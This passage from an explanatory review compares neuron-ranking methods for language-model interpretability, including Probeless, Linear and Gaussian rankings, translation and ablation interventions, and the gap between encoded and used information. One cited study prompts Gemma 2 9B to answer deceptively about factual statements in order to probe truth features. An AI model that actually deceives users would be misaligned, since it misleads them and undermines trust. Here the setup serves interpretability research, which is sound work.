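This explanation works for English but not for every language. The Spanish neurons average about two standard deviations from zero on Spanish text, and their mean in other languages is close to zero. Setting them to zero should therefore raise the loss about as much as setting them to that mean, but the first raised it by 0.165 and the second by 1.843. Something besides the distance from zero must matter for Spanish.

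Antverg and Belinkov didn't report the usual values of BERT's neurons, so it is unclear how much this explains their ablation result. The comparison with translation is also uneven, because translation moves the top neurons by up to eight times the difference between the class means, while ablation moves each neuron only as far as zero. The same doubt applies to the small effect that Cavus and colleagues found when they set hallucination neurons to zero.

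*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that replacing a neuron's value with either zero or a mean can push a model outside its normal range, which makes it hard to tell whether the neuron is important or the new value is just unusual. To avoid this, the study uses counterfactual ablation, which gives a neuron the value it takes on an altered version of the input. It also repeats the main comparison with zeros and means in one model, and both give the same pattern.

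### Which ranking finds neurons that change the output

Under translation, all three rankings did better than a random order, and the reversed rankings didn't affect the output. Antverg and Belinkov report CLWV at the saturation point for every setting. The table gives the averages over the 24 settings, with the average number of changed neurons in brackets. The last column gives the number of settings in which Probeless had a higher, equal or lower CLWV than Linear.

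| Models | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless | Probeless against Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 21% (93) | 16% (91) | 25% (59) | 19 higher, 0 equal, 5 lower |
| XLM-R | 20% (79) | 9% (90) | 20% (51) | 11 higher, 5 equal, 8 lower |
| Monolingual models | 36% (51) | 32% (53) | 36% (33) | 13 higher, 3 equal, 8 lower |

In multilingual BERT, Probeless is clearly ahead, and it needs fewer neurons than Linear in 20 of the 24 settings. Part of its lead may come from the test itself, because translation shifts neurons by the same mean differences that Probeless uses to rank them. In XLM-R, Probeless and Linear have the same average CLWV, but Probeless reaches it with fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov also describe the two as sharing the lead in XLM-R.

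To break the tie, Antverg and Belinkov then tested three monolingual models, one each for English, Spanish and French. They conclude that Probeless is again superior in most of these experiments. It does win in most settings, but the averages are practically equal because Probeless does much worse on French tense. In layer 2, for example, its CLWV on French tense is 13 percent, compared with 36 percent for Linear. All three rankings score higher and need fewer neurons in the monolingual models than in the multilingual ones, which they attribute to the monolingual models' relative simplicity and smaller vocabularies.

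Tense is the weak spot of Probeless in general. It accounts for 17 of the 21 settings in which Probeless scores below Linear, and in English Linear wins on tense in every layer of every model. In multilingual BERT the margins are small:

| English tense, multilingual BERT | Linear | Probeless |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 39% (60) | 38% (30) |
| Layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (30) |
| Layer 12 | 51% (60) | 46% (30) |

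Linear scores higher here but changes up to twice as many neurons. Which ranking is better depends on whether the goal is to change as many words as possible or as few neurons as possible. The same trade-off appears in layer 2 of XLM-R, where Linear reaches 22 percent with 60 neurons and Probeless reaches 21 percent with 30. It does not appear in the two later layers. In layer 7, for example, Linear reaches 34 percent with 50 neurons, while Probeless reaches only 9 percent with 60.

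Probeless also has a drawback that CLWV doesn't measure. In multilingual BERT, its error rate is significantly higher than that of the other two rankings, and the gap between its error rate and its CLWV is relatively large. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses, but that the model also uses some of them for other attributes. This makes Probeless less suitable for changing a word's gender without changing anything else.

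### Encoded and used information overlap

The Gaussian ranking does worst in these experiments. It scores below Linear in 20 of the 24 settings in multilingual BERT and in all 24 in XLM-R, although the Gaussian method generally gave the highest accuracy in the probing experiments. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same, so high probing accuracy doesn't mean that the model uses that information. They also take the result as further evidence that the Gaussian method did well in probing because its probe memorizes words, not because of its ranking.

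These two conclusions are in tension. If the Gaussian method did well only because of its probe, its ranking was not especially good at finding encoded information, so its poor result under translation isn't an example of encoded information going unused. The probing results support this reading at the relevant numbers of neurons. The Gaussian ranking reaches saturation at about 90 neurons on average. When the rankings were evaluated with the Linear probe, the Gaussian ranking already trailed the Linear ranking at 50 neurons and was last at 150.

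Probeless provides better evidence for the distinction. It ranked last on both probes with 50 neurons, but first under translation in multilingual BERT, with an average of 59 neurons. The probing ranks cover many more languages and attributes than the translation test, so the choice of settings could explain part of the reversal.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar partial overlap in a newer model, Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into thousands of learned features. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with a probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected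 by chance.

Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer between "true" and "false" for 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on the number of features. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Some of this difference is expected because the shared features were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. The difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with shared features flipping 12.2 percent and probe-only features 8.5 percent. Probe-only features still flipped far more answers than random ones, so a feature's weight in a probe is some evidence of whether the model uses it, but not enough to replace an intervention.

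## How much the intervention results show about use

Antverg and Belinkov argue from the translation experiments that the model uses the information in a ranking's top neurons, because shifting those neurons changes the gender, number or tense of the predicted word. They conclude that the ranking that changes the most words with the fewest neurons is the best at finding neurons the model uses. The argument holds only if a neuron's effect at an altered value reflects its role at normal values, the effect is specific to the attribute, and the test is fair to all rankings. Each condition is open to some doubt, the last most of all.

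### Do extreme values reveal normal use?

When β is 8, translation moves the highest-ranked neuron by eight times the distance between its class means. In the invented example, this moved neuron A from 1.1 to −5.3. The model's response to −5.3 may be weak evidence of whether it distinguishes 1.0 from 0.2, the neuron's averages for past and present tense.

This matters because BERT's later layers aren't linear. If they were, the change in a word's score would be a fixed weight times the shift, so an effect at eight times the normal difference would imply an eighth of that effect at the normal difference. Each layer also rescales the whole representation to a standard spread, so inflating a few neurons shrinks the values of all the others.

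Antverg and Belinkov found that low values of β changed the attribute of few words. Hundreds of other neurons may still have encoded the original tense, so that the top neurons needed exaggerated values to outweigh them. In that case the model uses the top neurons along with others. Alternatively, the model may react mainly to the abnormal values. The kind of error is some evidence that the intervention did more than damage the model, since a damaged model would be unlikely to turn "makes" into "made".

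Unusual values can also lead a model to the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions, including mean-difference shifts, move representations away from those that natural inputs produce. This can happen even when each neuron's value is ordinary on its own. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first value from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if it has no effect on later layers. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs don't activate, or if it changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't detect.

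Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four text generators to test whether researchers could notice them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention that pushed the model outside its natural range could activate them. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she", and the interventions included mean-difference shifts of up to five times the class difference. On the pronoun task, the distance between the altered representation and the nearest natural one was worse than chance at identifying the successful interventions that depended on a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). CLWV, which uses only the predicted word, couldn't identify them either.

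Liu and Chen then looked for the same problem in the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on later neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for the "is" or "are" task, but only with a method that excludes the directions most likely to carry the real signal and then searches for an effective one. Translation involves no such search. The check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal, and none of the four models closely resembles BERT. Even so, the low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia make it less likely that hidden pathways explain most of the translation results.

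### Are the effects specific to the attribute?

The gap between error rate and CLWV suggests that many of the neurons Probeless selects affect many things besides tense. This weakens the case for calling them tense neurons, though not the claim that the model uses them.

Part of the difficulty may come from treating a neuron as a single unit. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied entries of the representation, as Antverg and Belinkov did, and found that each topic or emotion tends to occupy its own range of a neuron's values. The values for each class have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the ranges partly overlap. Haider and colleagues therefore compared erasing a class by setting the chosen neurons to zero on every input with erasing it by setting a neuron to zero only when its value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for that class.

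In GPT-2, fine-tuned to sort encyclopedia articles into 14 categories, they chose the half of the neurons with the highest average activation for the target category:

| | Accuracy lost on the target category | Accuracy lost on the other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons set to zero | 81.0 points | 15.4 points |
| Only the category's range set to zero | 78.2 points | 1.5 points |

The range method did almost the same damage to the target and far less to everything else. It was much less selective in Llama 3.2 3B, where accuracy on the other categories still fell by 66.3 points, compared with 91.2 for whole neurons. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other categories, but both reduced the model's confidence, the range method by less.

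Some of this advantage is automatic, because the range method leaves a neuron unchanged on many inputs. Most of the comparison also concerns other labels of the same attribute, whereas the extra errors under Probeless could involve any property of the word. The closest evidence on general side effects is Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Perplexity rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when Haider and colleagues erased news topics by setting whole neurons to zero, but only to 8.0 when they used the range method.

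They also tested Probeless by zeroing the 30 percent of neurons it ranked highest on an emotion-recognition task. In GPT-2, accuracy fell by 52.4 points for the target emotion and 8.6 points for the others. In Llama it fell by 75.1 points for both, so the effect was not specific to the target. This may be partly because Probeless, when there are several labels, adds up the differences between all pairs, which gives one ranking for emotion in general rather than one for each emotion. Zeroing the same neurons for every target should hurt all emotions about equally, as it did in Llama, though this doesn't explain the GPT-2 result.

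### Probeless gets the largest shift

A bigger problem for comparing the rankings is that translation moves some rankings' neurons farther than others'. Antverg and Belinkov do not discuss this, but it follows from their two formulas.

Take an attribute with two labels, and let d be the distance between a neuron's two class means. Probeless sorts the neurons by d. Translation moves each neuron by d times a coefficient α, which depends only on the neuron's place in the ranking and gets smaller from each place to the next. The total distance that the top k neurons move is therefore

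Sₖ = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₖdₖ

where d₁ belongs to the neuron ranked first, d₂ to the neuron ranked second, and so on. Replacing one of these neurons with one that has a larger d increases the sum. So does moving a neuron with a larger d ahead of one with a smaller d, because it then gets a larger coefficient. The Probeless order leaves no such improvement to make, so no other ranking can produce a larger total shift, whatever the value of k. The same is true of the straight-line length of the shift, which uses the squares of the distances.

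The effect appears with the invented neurons A, B and C from the Probeless example, which have differences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose the coefficients for first, second and third place are 8, 3 and 0.

| Ranking | Total shift, top 1 | Total shift, top 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Probeless) | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | 6.4 + 3 × 0.5 = 7.9 |
| B, A, C | 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 4.0 + 3 × 0.8 = 6.4 |
| A, C, B | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | 6.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 6.7 |
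| C, B, A (Probeless reversed) | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.8 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.3 |

The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C select the same top two neurons, so they are equally good at finding two neurons the model uses. But the Probeless order shifts those neurons' activations 23 percent further in total and could change more words for that reason alone.

This also weakens one of the paper's consistency checks. Antverg and Belinkov found that reversing the rankings didn't affect the output. For Probeless, this was almost guaranteed, because the reversed order applies the largest coefficients to neurons whose class means barely differ. A larger shift could also help explain why Probeless has the highest error rate.

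When Haider and colleagues zeroed neurons, the ranking whose formula best matched the intervention again had the largest effect. Besides Probeless, they tested a ranking by the weights of a linear probe and one by average absolute activation, which is exactly how far zeroing moves a neuron on average. The ranking by average absolute activation lowered accuracy on the target emotion the most in both models, by 73.5 points in GPT-2 and 80.5 in Llama. The probe ranking lowered it by only 5.2 and 17.7 points.

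If the later layers were linear, a neuron's contribution to the model's choice of tense would be its class difference times its weight in those layers. A neuron with a large difference can therefore contribute more, and Probeless is right to look for it. But the translation test can't separate the two factors. Probeless might do better because its neurons have large weights, or only because the intervention moves them further.

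The size of the shift can't be the whole explanation, because Probeless sometimes does worse even with the larger shift. For English tense in layer 12 of XLM-R, both the Linear and the Probeless rankings reach saturation at 50 neurons. The Probeless shift is at least as large, but its CLWV is 19 percent, compared with 35 percent for Linear. The gap is even wider in layer 7. The neurons ranked highest by Linear there must affect the output more per unit of movement. This may be because XLM-R has some neurons with very large values, which Probeless could rank first even if tense explains little of their variation.

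French tense, where Probeless does worst in the monolingual models, is a less clear case. With more than two labels, Probeless ranks neurons by the differences between all pairs of labels, but translation moves each word along only one of those differences. The Probeless shift is therefore no longer guaranteed to be the largest for every pair.

A fair comparison would rescale the shifts so that, for any number k of neurons changed, every ranking moves the representation equally far. Measuring each neuron's shift in its own standard deviations would also keep neurons with a wide range from dominating the distance. If Probeless still came first, that would support the claim that it finds the neurons the model uses most. If its lead disappeared, the original lead would mostly have been due to larger shifts.

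Researchers already use controls of this kind. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how steering affects a vision-language model's judgment of hazards, pairs each selected neuron with another from the same layer, whose average absolute activation is within 10 percent of the selected neuron's where possible. For steering along a direction, it compares the result with steering along random directions of the same length.

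### IDANI: the same shift in a practical task

In their follow-up, *IDANI*, Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov (2022) used the same method to help a model handle unfamiliar kinds of text. They fine-tuned BERT on one domain, such as airline reviews, and tested it on another, such as DVD reviews. They ranked the neurons in the last layer by how well each distinguished the two domains. For each new text, they then shifted the top neurons toward their mean in the familiar domain, with the same decreasing coefficients, and passed the result to the unchanged classifier.

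They tested 52 pairs of domains across three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and finding the product features a review mentions. With the defaults from the earlier paper (β = 8 and k = 50), the Probeless and Linear rankings each improved scores by 0.25 points on average. Probeless clearly helped in 21 pairs and hurt in nine, while Linear helped in 23 and hurt in seven.

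The results were very different when Antverg and colleagues chose the best β and k for each pair in hindsight. Probeless then gained 1.77 points on average and Linear 0.93, and Probeless was ahead in 47 of the 52 pairs. The largest gain was 18.8 points, for finding product features in laptop reviews after training on restaurant reviews. They describe Probeless's lead as consistent with the earlier finding that it is better for interventions.

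Choosing the best result in hindsight inflates both averages. The options included changing no neurons, so neither ranking could do worse than the original model, and the best of many results is partly due to chance. Choosing this way makes the comparison somewhat fairer in one respect, because the Linear ranking could make up for a smaller shift with a higher β. But β stopped at 10, and a domain comparison has two labels, so Probeless could still produce the larger maximum shift.

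Without labelled examples from the new domain, a user can't know which settings are best. Antverg and colleagues found no number of neurons (k) that suited every pair of domains. Going from airline to DVD reviews worked better with fewer than 50 neurons, while another pair kept improving up to about 100. They recommend tuning both settings on a small labelled sample. Probeless had no advantage at the default settings, but with tuning its advantage might become useful in practice.

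### Other evidence that encoded and used information differ

The distinction between encoded and used information doesn't depend on Probeless outperforming other ranking methods. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models copy a website's name or IP address from a record in the prompt. A neuron in their study is one dimension of an attention head's output, and attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. They found the heads that mattered most for this task, then ranked the neurons in those heads in two ways.

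The causal ranking scored each neuron by how much less likely the correct answer became when the neuron was set to zero. The correlational ranking scored each neuron by information gain, or how much its value reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt asks for network information or poses an arithmetic question. The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons were different but in the same head, and in the last they were in different heads.

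Comparing only the first-ranked neurons is a strict test, since two nearly identical rankings can have different first neurons. The rankings also measure slightly different things, recognizing a network question and copying the right address. The disagreement therefore doesn't come only from the difference between correlation and causation.

Kadir and colleagues then used the neuron with the largest causal effect as a detector of network questions. On held-out data from the original source, its AUROC was at least 0.969 in four models. On records from a different source, it fell below 0.5, the level of guessing, in three of the five, while detectors that used whole heads stayed at 0.971 or higher. The distinction therefore also applies in the other direction, since a neuron that affects the model's answer can be an unreliable indicator of what the model is doing.

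Sparse autoencoder features show a similar division. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in Gemma 2 on two properties. A feature has a high input score if the words that activate it match the words its direction in the model points to. It has a high output score if amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce those words.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had come just before. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero, yet amplifying it moderately made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

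Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, but that figure compares their results with scores published earlier. Against their own rerun without the filter, the steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The filter also removes the concepts whose features work badly, which raises the average by itself. Still, people who want to steer a model have good reason to use the output score. It measures the effect of amplifying a feature, so it should predict the effect of steering with that feature better than an input score does.

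Tiwari and colleagues found that only about 12 percent of their truth probe's top features were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. They also checked the size of their interventions. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe took away 13.9 percent of the representation's length and flipped 6.1 percent of answers. Removing 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model took away 5.7 percent of the length but flipped 12.1 percent of answers. Because the second intervention was smaller, size can't explain why it flipped more answers.

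Choosing features only by the model's sensitivity to them flipped 5.4 percent of answers, no better than choosing them by the probe. Sensitivity measures the effect of a slight change in a feature, but removing a feature that is nearly always zero changes little. The most effective set was chosen by both the features' alignment with the probe and how active they were, and it flipped 17.6 percent. Strongly active features probably also make the intervention larger, so this comparison needs the same control for size as the Probeless results.
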